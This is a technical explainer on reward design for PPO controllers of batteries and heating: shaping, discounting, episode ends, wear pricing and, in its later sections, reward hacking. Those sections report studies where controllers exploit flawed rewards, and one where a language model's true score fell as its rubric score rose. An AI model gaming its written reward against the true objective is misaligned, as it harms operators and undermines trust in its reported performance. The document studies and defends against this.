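It is also unclear whether PPO's results would have been so close to the others'. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and SAC with the same soft reward for eight simulated houses in Morocco. At least one house was outside its comfort range in 15.4% of time steps under PPO and 37.8% under SAC, but PPO used 35% more energy.

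The two results may be compatible. Liebeskind's team tuned the training settings separately at each weight, and its algorithms also performed very differently at low weights but similarly once the weight changed. Ziadi and colleagues report only one balance between energy and comfort, so a different weight might have given PPO results like SAC's. But a weight that works well with SAC could give a PPO controller a quite different balance between cost and service, so an engineer who changes the algorithm has to test the weights again.

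## Storage: paying now for a benefit that comes later

Charging a battery costs money, and the savings come hours later. In the example factory, topping up the battery with cheap power adds €4.00 to the bill in the first two hours and cuts it by €9.72 in the evening. The rewards for those first two hours include only the €4.00 cost. Whether PPO credits the evening saving to the earlier charging depends on the reward, the discount factor and when each training episode ends.

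### Why a learner may leave the battery idle

Early in training, PPO picks commands almost at random, and buying power to store usually loses money under random commands. Suppose power costs €0.10 per kWh for eight hours and €0.30 in the evening that follows, and the controller is equally likely to charge, wait or discharge in each hour. Energy bought at the start stays in the battery until evening only if eight commands in a row are charge or wait, which has a probability of $(2/3)^8$, or about 4%. Otherwise, the battery returns 0.81 kWh for each kWh bought while power still costs €0.10. On average, a kWh bought for €0.10 saves only €0.087.

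PPO evaluates each command by what happens next under the current policy, so it makes charging less likely. Charging would pay if the policy kept the energy until evening, but a policy that rarely charges generates little experience of using stored energy. At these prices, buying energy breaks even under random commands only if the evening is at most five hours away. Learning to store surplus solar energy is easier because storing it costs nothing.

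### A reward measured against the average price

*Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2017) addresses this problem for a battery that only trades with the grid. It uses Q-learning, an older method than PPO that stores a table of the estimated value of each command in each situation. The controller observed the current price and the energy in the battery, and could charge at full power, wait or discharge at full power.

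The plain reward was the profit in each step. With $p_t$ as the price, $c_t$ as the energy charged and $d_t$ as the energy discharged, it is

$$r_t = p_t(d_t - c_t)$$

Wang and Zhang found that the negative reward for charging made the controller too cautious. Their alternative compares the price with a moving average $\bar p_t$ of past prices:

$$r_t = (p_t - \bar p_t)(d_t - c_t), \qquad \bar p_t = (1-\kappa)\,\bar p_{t-1} + \kappa\, p_t$$

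The parameter $\kappa$ controls how quickly the average follows the price. The agent now earns an immediate positive reward when it charges at a price below the average or discharges at a price above it.

Wang and Zhang tested both rewards on 1,500 hours of random prices between 0 and 1. Neither made any profit for the first 300 hours, but by the end the average-price reward had led to 166% more profit than the plain one. On New England's real prices for 2016, the average-price reward made a high profit, while the plain reward made none because the controller traded when prices were flat and missed the large differences. In a further test with an 8 MWh battery, the average-price reward earned $28,027, compared with $5,845 for an existing trading rule that relied on an advance estimate of the price range.

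These profits accumulated during training, so they partly measure how fast each controller learned. They don't show that the plain reward would still be worse after much longer training.

Both rewards also leave out conversion losses, although Wang and Zhang include these losses in the profit they want to maximise. As with the dairy-farm reward, some trades that lose money therefore count as gains.

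### Why the average price helps

Subtracting the plain reward from the average-price reward leaves

$$\bar p_t(c_t - d_t) = \bar p_t(E_t - E_{t-1})$$

where $E_t$ is the energy in the battery after step $t$. The average-price reward therefore equals the profit plus the average price times the change in stored energy. It treats a charged kWh as something the operator now owns, worth the average price, and takes that value off again when the battery discharges.

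If the average price stays constant, the extra terms add up to $\bar p\,(E_T - E_0)$ over a whole run, because everything between the first and last steps cancels. A battery that starts and ends empty therefore gets the same total under both rewards, but the average-price reward gives much of it earlier.

This is close to a general method called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that gives each state a rough value. Every step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

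$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The reason is the same cancellation. Over $N$ steps, the discounted extras add up to

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, because the controller can't change its starting state. The $\gamma$ in the formula must match the discount factor the training software applies. Without discounting, every run must eventually reach an end state where the potential is zero.

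Ng and colleagues also showed the converse of the theorem, that any other kind of bonus for moving between states, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can change the optimal policy in some environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, describes a well-known example. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the start and collected the bonus on every lap. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each kWh a battery delivers can collect bonuses by charging and discharging it needlessly. A potential-based bonus removes this incentive because returning to an earlier state subtracts the reward that leaving it added.

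The battery's potential is $\Phi = \bar p E$, the stored energy valued at the average price. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values include the potential. Wang and Zhang started their Q-table at zero, which amounts to assuming that stored energy is worthless. Their average-price reward worked much like starting the table with stored energy valued at the average price.

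Something similar holds for PPO. Its surprise on the shaped reward, with value estimate $V$, is

$$r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is the ordinary surprise for a value estimate of $V + \Phi$. In the example factory's second hour, charging at full power instead of storing only the surplus costs an extra €3.00 and puts 27 kWh more into the battery. If an untrained value network predicts zero everywhere, this command has a surprise of −3.00. With a potential of €0.20 per stored kWh it has a surprise of +2.40, ignoring the discount.

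The head start lasts only until the value network predicts accurately for the current policy, because the advantages are then the same with or without shaping. A potential therefore helps only if the policy learns to buy low and hold before that point. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but not that it speeds up learning. The paper also cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, changed how well neural networks learned.

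A designer who uses this method can leave conversion losses out of the potential, since the theorem allows any potential. The cost term still has to include them.

### Three ways the average-price reward departs from the theorem

The first departure comes at the end of the episode, when the average-price reward credits leftover energy at $\bar p$ per kWh. This had little effect in Wang and Zhang's 1,500-hour test, because the battery held only one hour's worth of trading, but the effect can be large in a one-day episode. If the night price is €0.10 per kWh and the average is €0.20, a controller can fill the battery in the last hour and collect the difference as reward for energy that nobody uses.

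Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that such a term can favour the wrong outcome. In his example, one end state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives nothing and has a potential of 1,000. At any discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped reward is higher for the end state that gives nothing. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including episodes that stop only because time is up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is needed because each step subtracts the potential added by the previous one, so any potential added at the last step is never subtracted.

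For a battery, this remedy restores the plain reward exactly, so leftover energy again has no value. Shaping preserves the policy that is optimal for the reward as written, even when the operator wants a different one.

Discounting also makes the average-price reward depart from the theorem, which requires adding $\bar p\,(\gamma E_t - E_{t-1})$, whereas the reward adds $\bar p\,(E_t - E_{t-1})$. The difference, $(1-\gamma)\,\bar p E_t$, is a small bonus in every step for holding energy, and it can offset a discount factor that is too low. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 per hour, the average price is €0.20, and the price is €0.28 now and €0.40 in six hours. Under the plain reward, selling later is worth only 21 cents after discounting, so the controller sells now. Under the average-price reward, selling now is worth 8 cents and selling later is worth 10.6 cents after discounting, so the controller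 waits and earns more money.

But when the price is below the average, the same reward encourages pointless waiting. If the price is €0.18 now and €0.17 in six hours, selling scores −2 cents now and −1.6 cents later, so the controller waits for the lower price. Wang and Zhang did not test how much of their improvement came from this reward rather than from the head start.

Finally, the average changes over time. The reward credits energy at the average on the day it is stored and debits it at the average on the day it is discharged. The following table shows the effect on one kWh, ignoring losses and discounting.

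| Average price (€) | Bought at (€) | Sold at (€) | Profit (€) | Average-price reward (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| rises from 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the controller loses 7 cents but scores 3. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and hourly prices, the average moves halfway to a new price level in about seven hours, so such shifts can happen within a day.

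The repair is to revalue the stored energy at every step. Bahrpeyma sets out the rule, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012: subtract the old potential of the state the controller leaves and add the new potential of the state it reaches. For the battery, the extra term becomes

$$F_t = \gamma\,\bar p_t E_t - \bar p_{t-1} E_{t-1}$$

A kWh held while the average falls from €0.20 to €0.10 then loses 10 cents of credit, and the last row of the table correctly comes to −0.07. The guarantee applies to a controller that observes everything the potential depends on, so the observation must include the average price. Wang and Zhang's controller observed only the current price and the battery level.

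### A comparison with PPO

*Optimizing Battery Storage Systems in Energy Microgrids*, by Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin, compared rewards for a PPO controller. The team simulated a transport hub near Rome with a large solar plant and a 10 MWh battery, which was as efficient as the example factory's and could store only solar energy. One reward was based on earnings. Another scored the battery's use against the day's price range and penalised leaving it idle at certain times. Two more combined these rewards with different weights.

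They conclude that the usage reward did best and was the only one to beat a plant with no battery. Their table gives it the lowest figure in a column headed "earning", which fits that conclusion only if the column shows net cost. If it does, the usage reward cut the year's cost by 1.7%, from €5.72 million to €5.63 million, while the other three rewards raised it by 0.2% to 0.7%.

The earnings reward had a flaw unrelated to delay, which weakens the result as evidence for rewarding the controller early. As printed, the reward adds up the cost of purchases, the revenue from exports and the cost avoided by using the hub's own energy. Purchased energy plus own energy always equals the load, so the first and last terms add up to the price of the whole load, which the battery can't change. The battery can therefore affect only the export revenue. Storing a kWh for the evening means exporting one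 less, which lowers the reward.

The trained controller left the battery almost idle, and Ghione and colleagues suspected the reward was pushing it towards exports. If the software subtracts the purchase cost instead, each kWh of own energy counts twice. The reward differs from the electricity bill in both cases, so the comparison can't show how PPO would have performed with the bill itself as the reward.

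Ghione and colleagues also point out that 515 training episodes may have been too few for the earnings reward, and that the usage reward's smaller values may have made training more stable. Because the usage reward is given for charging as well as discharging, a controller could collect it by cycling the battery for no purpose.

### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

A discount factor that is too low discourages storage even when the controller has learned perfectly. In the Darmstadt factory, the controller issues a command every 180 seconds, so 12 hours contain 240 steps. A reward 12 hours away keeps about 9% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ (since $0.99^{240} \approx 0.09$) and about 79% at $\gamma = 0.999$.

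Suppose the controller can buy a kWh for 10 cents and use it 12 hours later to save 24.3 cents. With a discount factor of 0.999, the saving counts as 19 cents, so buying pays. With a discount factor of 0.99, it counts as 2 cents, so the optimal policy is not to buy. At these prices, buying pays with the lower factor only if the saving comes within about four and a half hours. More training would not help, and neither would potential-based shaping, since it preserves the optimal policy for the same discount factor.

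A high discount factor is necessary but makes learning harder. When PPO estimates the advantage, it also discounts later prediction errors by a second factor, $\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a common value, an error 240 steps later has a weight of a few millionths. The saving can therefore influence the decision to charge only through the value network, which has to learn that a full battery in the morning is worth more than an empty one. The network also has to predict rewards summed over a much longer period, and these sums vary more.

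In *Improving the learning process of deep reinforcement learning agents*, Jacobs, Ghane and colleagues gradually raised the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.99 over five rounds of training. Every ten minutes, their PPO controller set the temperature of the water that a central heating plant supplied to 24 simulated flats. The building stores heat, so the controller can warm it before an expensive hour. When $\gamma$ is 0.8, a reward one hour away keeps 26% of its weight and a reward 12 hours away keeps practically none. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 12 hours away keeps 48%.

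The schedule worked when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the networks, was also cut from 0.001 to 0.00001. For controllers trained to reduce costs, the combined score for cost and comfort was 3–15% better than with the other schedules that worked. In the simplest of three heating systems, the controller reduced costs by 4% and the rooms' shortfall from their target temperature by 27%, compared with a controller trained with fixed settings. It did so by raising the water temperature when power was cheap, but used more energy overall.

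Raising the discount factor without cutting the learning rate failed in the same system. The controller kept the water at about 21°C, and the flats fell short of their target temperature by 38.6 kelvin-hours a day, compared with 2.0 under the combined schedule. The controller had apparently learned at a low discount factor that heating only costs money, and did not unlearn this when the factor rose.

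In a system with hot-water tanks, the combined schedule scored best because hot water was too cold only 1.4% of the time, against 12.4% with fixed settings, but it cost more over the test month (€1,765 against €1,361). The scores also need caution because Jacobs and colleagues tested every controller on a single February. For controllers trained to save energy instead of money, the combined schedule was not consistently better, probably because saving energy gives less reason to shift heating to another hour.

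### Draining the battery at the end of an episode

Many simulators run one day at a time and stop at midnight. If the reward gives no value to energy left in the battery, the best policy is to use it all before then.

Suppose the example factory's battery holds 50 kWh late in the evening, when power costs €0.30 per kWh. Discharging it then delivers 45 kWh and saves €13.50. Waiting until the next morning, when power costs €0.60 per kWh, would save €27.00, provided the battery can't be recharged in between. A controller trained on one-day episodes that end at midnight learns to discharge the battery in the evening, and in operation it would do so every night.

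Draining the battery is sometimes the right choice. If the factory can refill it overnight at €0.10 per kWh, replacing the 50 kWh costs €5.56, so it's better to use the energy in the evening. With these figures, draining saves money whenever the overnight price is below about €0.24 per kWh. An engineer therefore can't identify the fault from an empty battery at midnight alone.

The fault also distorts tests. If a one-day test starts with the example battery full and lets it end empty, the controller gets 90 kWh of free energy, worth up to €27.00. The teaching example in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* avoids this. Its battery starts and ends the day empty, so the trained controller's reduction in cost from $191.58 to $180.19 is a fair result for one day. However, the controller trained and ran on the same 24 hours, so nothing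 in its training taught it what energy is worth the next morning.

One fix is to add a terminal value, a credit for each kWh left in the battery when the episode ends. In the example, any credit above €0.27 per kWh makes the controller keep the stored energy, which is worth €0.54 per kWh. A credit set at the average price of €0.20 would be too low, because the 50 kWh would earn only €10.00 and the controller would still drain the battery.

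A flat credit per stored kWh can also be too high. The battery discharges at no more than 50 kW, so if the high price lasts one hour, it can deliver at most 50 kWh at that price. A controller credited €0.54 for every stored kWh would buy power at €0.30 until the battery was full, although any energy left after that hour might be worth much less.

The credit should therefore depend on how much energy is left and on what the operator expects next. Jiang and Powell (2014), in *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage*, estimated the value of stored energy for a battery in New York, whose operator must bid an hour ahead without knowing how full the battery will be. Their method calculates what each level of stored energy is worth at the end of each hour. It learns faster by using the fact that more stored energy is never worth less.

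Another fix is to require the battery to end each day at a set level, often the level it started from. This rule is easy to check and keeps comparisons fair, but the set level doesn't depend on what the next day will be like. The following table shows the saving from the factory's 50 kWh under each rule. On the sunny day, surplus solar energy would fill the battery from empty, so energy kept overnight saves nothing.

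| Rule at midnight | Before a morning at €0.60 | Before a sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| No value for leftover energy | €13.50 | €13.50 |
| Flat credit of €0.54 per stored kWh | €27.00 | €0 |
| Battery must end with 50 kWh | €27.00 | €0 |
| Credit based on an accurate forecast | €27.00 | €13.50 |

Longer episodes avoid the need for a credit on most days. In a 30-day episode, the controller experiences the next morning's prices after every midnight but the last. If its observation does not reveal which day is the last, it will mostly learn the right behaviour. The discount factor must also be high enough. Eight hours contain 160 three-minute steps, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward eight hours away keeps only 20% of its weight. The €27.00 then counts as €5.41, and the controller drains the battery every night however long the episode lasts. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the €27.00 counts as about €23.

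Randomising when episodes start and stop prevents any one hour from always being the last. But if an episode can stop at any step, training favours early rewards even more than discounting already does. A constant chance $q$ of stopping at each step has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by $1-q$. With three-minute steps, $\gamma = 0.999$ and an average episode of one day, a reward 12 hours away keeps 48% of its weight, compared with 79% without random stopping.

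With PPO, a simpler fix is available when an episode stops only because time is up. The software can use the value network's prediction for the final state instead of zero, so the leftover energy has whatever value the network has learned for it. The network can learn that value only if other episodes run through the night and the following morning, so the method works best with episodes that start at different hours and battery levels.

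### Pricing battery wear

Battery wear has the opposite timing, because the controller uses the battery today and the operator pays for a new one years later. Any practical discount factor would give that cost almost no weight, so the reward has to penalize wear as it happens.

The simplest method divides the replacement cost by the amount of energy the battery can handle in its life. Suppose the example factory's battery costs €20,000 and lasts 4,000 full cycles. Each cycle then costs €5. A full cycle takes in 111.1 kWh and delivers 90, so the wear charge is about 2.5 cents per kWh of throughput. Buying at €0.10 and using the energy at €0.30 saves €15.89 per cycle before wear, which more than covers the €5. If the battery lasted only 1,000 cycles, each would cost €20, and the factory would save money by leaving the battery idle.

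Both lifetimes are realistic. Jiang and Powell give a range from about 1,000 cycles for lead–acid batteries to 5,000 for vanadium flow batteries before capacity falls to around 80%. They account for wear by giving the battery an allowance of discharges rather than setting a price per kWh, and can reduce the revenue counted from each sale as the allowance runs out. In one version, a sale counts for half its price when half the allowance is left. This encourages the controller to save discharges for high prices, but the reduction is used only for planning, and the operator does not lose that money.

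A fixed charge per kWh treats ten shallow cycles like one deep cycle, though deep cycles usually do more damage. It also ignores temperature, and the ageing that occurs while a battery sits unused. A simulated battery can account for these. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* uses one that tracks charge, temperature and state of health, which is the remaining capacity as a share of the original. The wear cost in each step is

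$$\frac{h_{t-1} - h_t}{1 - h_{\text{end}}}\,R$$

where $h_t$ is the state of health, $h_{\text{end}}$ the level at which the operator replaces the battery, and $R$ the replacement cost. The study used a 21 kWh battery with a replacement cost of €3,000. If the operator replaces it at 80% health, each percentage point lost costs €150. At 60% it costs €75. Both are within the usual range, so a detailed battery model can still leave the price of wear uncertain by a factor of two.

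The study trained PPO on data from Italian households and tested it on 28 other households over a different year. The controller decided how much surplus solar energy to store and how much of each shortfall to cover from the battery. It could not buy power to store, so the only cost of charging was the revenue lost by not exporting that energy.

Leaving the battery idle was the best fixed rule, because battery wear under the other rules cost more than they saved. PPO's total cost, including wear, was 6.7% lower than with an idle battery and 3.2% lower than with an earlier reinforcement learning design trained at constant prices and a constant outdoor temperature. From about June to September, however, PPO did no better than these alternatives.

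The best use of the battery depended on the price of energy relative to the price of wear. Leaving the battery idle was best when the researchers cut energy prices to a tenth, and the best strategy moved towards using it as much as possible when they doubled them. Varying the replacement cost between €200 and €10,000 showed the same pattern. They retrained the controller for each energy price, so the results don't show how well an existing policy would work after prices changed. A policy trained with a replacement cost of €3,000 would still be based on that figure after battery prices had fallen, and would use the battery too little until someone retrained it.

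## Why stronger optimisation makes a wrong reward worse

An outdated price for battery wear does little harm while the controller is too poorly trained to act on it. As PPO gets better at maximising the reward, the plant's behaviour follows the reward formula more closely, including its mistakes. Whether this damages the plant depends on how the written reward and the true objective each rank the policies that training can reach.

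### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected total under the written reward and $J_2$ is the expected total under the true objective. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the written reward and lowers the true objective.

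The next table applies this to the example factory. Lost output costs €5 per unserved kWh, and battery wear costs 2.5 cents per kWh of throughput. The last policy leaves the battery idle on a random 27% of days and buys cheap power on the others.

| Policy | Bill (€) | Bill and lost output (€) | Bill, lost output and wear (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle battery | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Store surplus | 21.42 | 21.42 | 24.14 |
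| Store surplus, buy cheap power | 15.70 | 15.70 | 20.23 |
| Store surplus, drop remaining load | 0.00 | 357.00 | 359.72 |
| Random mix of idle and cheap power | 21.18 | 21.18 | 24.48 |

Suppose the operator cares about the bill and lost output, but the reward counts only the bill. This pair of measures is hackable, because switching from buying cheap power to dropping load lowers the bill by €15.70 but raises the operator's total cost by €341.30. The two measures are identical for the three fixed policies that serve all demand, and for any random mixture of them, because none of these policies loses any output.

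Adding battery wear to the bill doesn't change the order of the three load-serving policies, so comparing only those policies wouldn't show that leaving wear out is a mistake. But switching from storing the surplus to the random mix lowers the average bill by 24 cents a day and raises the full cost by 35 cents.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose commands at random, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it gives each command in each state. Each reward therefore has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises the expected total of one reward and lowers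 that of the other.

The result applies to PPO because PPO trains stochastic policies. Considering only policies that score well on the written reward, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

The result reverses for a finite set of policies if at least two of them behave differently. Every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. An operator choosing between four finished policies has a finite set, but PPO does not while it trains. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room alone would score higher than cleaning the other two. A reward can safely omit things that together matter less than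 any single thing it counts, but unserved demand in the factory matters far too much to leave out.

Restricting the commands can also help. If the controller can't disconnect machines and supply never fails for other reasons, the remaining policies can't change the omitted term, so the bill alone ranks them correctly except for differences in wear.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair doesn't always lead to hacking. Their definition also ignores the size of the loss, so 35 cents counts the same as €341. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies a harmless kind of error for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. If a bad outcome's score is wrong but still below the average when training starts, training generally won't make that outcome more likely. Pricing an unserved kWh at €1 instead of €5 is such an error if training starts from the idle battery. Dropping the load scores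 −71.40 at €1 and −357 at €5, both well below the starting average of −36.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

The theory shows when the true objective can fall, but not how often it does. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations, none of which involved energy dispatch. One was road traffic, with a few automated cars among human drivers. Another was an epidemic modelled on Austin, Texas, in which the controller tightened or relaxed social distancing. The others were insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained controllers on nine wrong rewards, using PPO for traffic and the epidemic, and also scored them on the true reward.

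They sort the errors into three kinds. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, such as a penalty of €0.20 for an unserved kWh. With an ontological error, the reward uses the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as battery throughput instead of money saved. With a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or period, such as the power drawn through only one of a site's two grid connections.

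| Simulation | Error in the written reward | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalised too little | misweighted | no | no |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | misweighted | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of journey time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
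| Epidemic | health penalised too little | misweighted | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | smooth movement counted too little | misweighted | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of treatment cost | ontological | yes | no |

The results in the table come from enlarging the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, larger networks tended to earn more of the written reward and less of the true one. Six of the cases used PPO to train the controllers, and in four of those the true reward fell, each time suddenly.

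The clearest example is a car joining a highway from a ramp, with average speed as the written reward. Smaller neural networks let the car merge, which slows the traffic behind it a little. Larger networks stop it on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, so average speed goes up, but average journey time gets much longer because the car on the ramp is stuck.

Pan and colleagues tested three other ways to strengthen optimisation, each in one simulation. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both the written and the true reward, then lowered the true one. The table lists this game as harmless, so the figure of five out of nine might have been higher if they had varied training time in every case. In the traffic simulation, rounding the acceleration commands less coarsely left the written reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation,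 testing more people gave the controller better information and had a similar but smaller effect.

In most cases the written and true rewards were strongly correlated, even for controllers that had exploited the difference between them. A high correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

Whether the insulin case counts as a failure depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. The larger networks kept the patient at lower risk but used more insulin, and the researchers scored this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Later work with the same simulator, described below, made health the true objective and cost the written reward.

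### Does this carry over to energy dispatch?

The theorem holds for any plant that fits its assumptions, which include a finite number of states and commands. The experimental pattern is less certain to carry over, because dropping load takes one command and the saving comes in the same hour. A weak learner can therefore find this strategy almost as easily as a strong one.

Stronger optimisation matters more for schemes whose rewards come later. For example, a controller can inflate a savings bonus by first leaving the battery idle. At €0.30 per kWh, this costs €14.58 a day for five days and then earns €14.58 a day for the other 25. With hourly steps, the scheme scores €27 less than normal operation at a discount factor of 0.99 and €176 more at 0.999, with the switch at about 0.994. An engineer who raises the discount factor so that the controller can plan its storage would also make the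 scheme worthwhile. These figures are calculated, not experimental, but they show the same kind of sudden change.

No controlled study of energy dispatch appears to have tested this effect, even in 2025 and 2026, though the literature is large and one may exist. Recent evidence comes from other fields. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a list of marking criteria as the written reward. On separate test questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score on the written criteria kept rising to 72%.

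Such a test would not be hard to build. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) puts a known gap between the written and true rewards into its simulator to measure exactly how much a repair helps. The grid-storage task of Ramanujam and colleagues lets the controller disconnect load but charges a price for it. A researcher could train controllers with that price set too low, score them at the correct price, and vary the network size and training time.

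### Comparing PPO runs

Engineers usually tune PPO by trying several settings and keeping the run with the highest reward. If the reward is wrong, this selects the run that exploits it best. Suppose an engineer trains the factory's controller ten times on the bill alone. In nine runs the controller learns to buy cheap power and scores −15.70. In the other it learns to drop the load and scores zero, so the engineer keeps that run.

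A better score after more training therefore doesn't show that the plant runs better. For every saved policy, the software should separately log the bill, unserved energy, curtailment, battery throughput and peak draw, in euros, kWh and kW. It should calculate them from the simulated meters, because reusing the reward code would copy its errors. The engineer can then discard the tenth run for its 71.4 kWh of unserved demand. Behaviour can change suddenly, so good figures from a small network or a short run are weak evidence about a larger network or a longer run. The engineer therefore has to compare the figures again after every change of settings.

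Another option is to stop training before the true objective falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, if the engineer can state an upper limit on how far the written reward differs from the true one. If the engineer sets that limit too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

Logs show that something went wrong, but not whether the reward or the training caused it. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, illustrates the difference in a small grid with a pit. Entering the pit is the best policy under the written reward when the reward for doing so is above about 7.8. With that reward set to 20, the learner entered the pit with all ten random seeds. Poor learning can produce the same behaviour even when the reward is sound, and the tool's developers at first mistook one such case for reward hacking. The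 two causes can be told apart by calculating the exact best policy for the written reward and comparing it with the learned policy. For a plant as small as the example factory, an ordinary optimiser can calculate the best policy before any training.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a controller exploits a reward by doing things that nobody did before, one repair is to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. PPO's own limit doesn't do this, because it measures the distance from the last update. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure the distance from a fixed, trusted policy. They call the written reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward while the trusted policy runs. Reward hacking then means ending up with less true reward than the trusted policy earns. To prevent it, training maximises

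$$J_1(\pi) - \beta\sqrt{\chi^2(m_\pi \,\|\, m_{\text{trusted}})}, \qquad \beta = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $m_\pi$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on each combination of state and command, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the written reward under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, takes the ratio of the new share to the old one, averages it over the new policy's behaviour and subtracts 1.

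Suppose the factory's trusted controller stores the surplus on nine days out of ten and also buys cheap power on the tenth, and that each day is a single decision. A policy that always buys cheap power does so ten times as often, so the divergence is 9 and its square root is 3. The average bill falls from €20.85 to €15.70. If $\beta$ is €1, the penalty is €3, which is less than the €5.15 saved, so the change is still worth making. The trusted controller never drops load, so a policy that did would have an infinite divergence, and no saving could offset the penalty.

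Choosing $\beta$ is difficult. If wear doesn't matter, the bill and the true objective match perfectly in a log where all demand was served, so their correlation is 1 and the formula sets $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but only for policies that never do anything the trusted policy never did, and PPO alone does not enforce that condition. If the log instead has 90% of days storing the surplus, 9% buying cheap power and 1% dropping load, the correlation drops to about −0.75, because the lowest bills fall on the days with by far the largest losses. A few simulated days of deliberately bad operation can therefore reveal a fault that would not show up in years of good records.

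Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in several simulations, including three that Pan and colleagues had used. The next table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
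| Penalty for unfamiliar commands | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty for unfamiliar states and commands | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Policies trained on the written reward alone did far worse than the trusted policy in all three cases, confirming the earlier finding that such rewards can do serious harm. Comparing only the commands was not enough for insulin, because slightly smaller doses add up over time to a very different blood-sugar level. A battery controller that charges a little less at every step would drift towards an empty battery in the same way.

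Staying close to a trusted policy also limits the benefit. With the stronger penalty, the controller achieved 84% of the possible improvement in the traffic simulation and 86% in the insulin simulation, but only 11% in the epidemic simulation. These results use the best penalty weight for each simulation, which the researchers chose using the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this choice is impossible when the true reward is unknown. In their rerun of the epidemic experiment, the same method raised the written reward from −12.01 to −10.61 but lowered the true reward from −12.01 to −12.84, so it failed by its own definition. One weakness they found is that the original method undertrained the neural network that estimates how unfamiliar each situation is.

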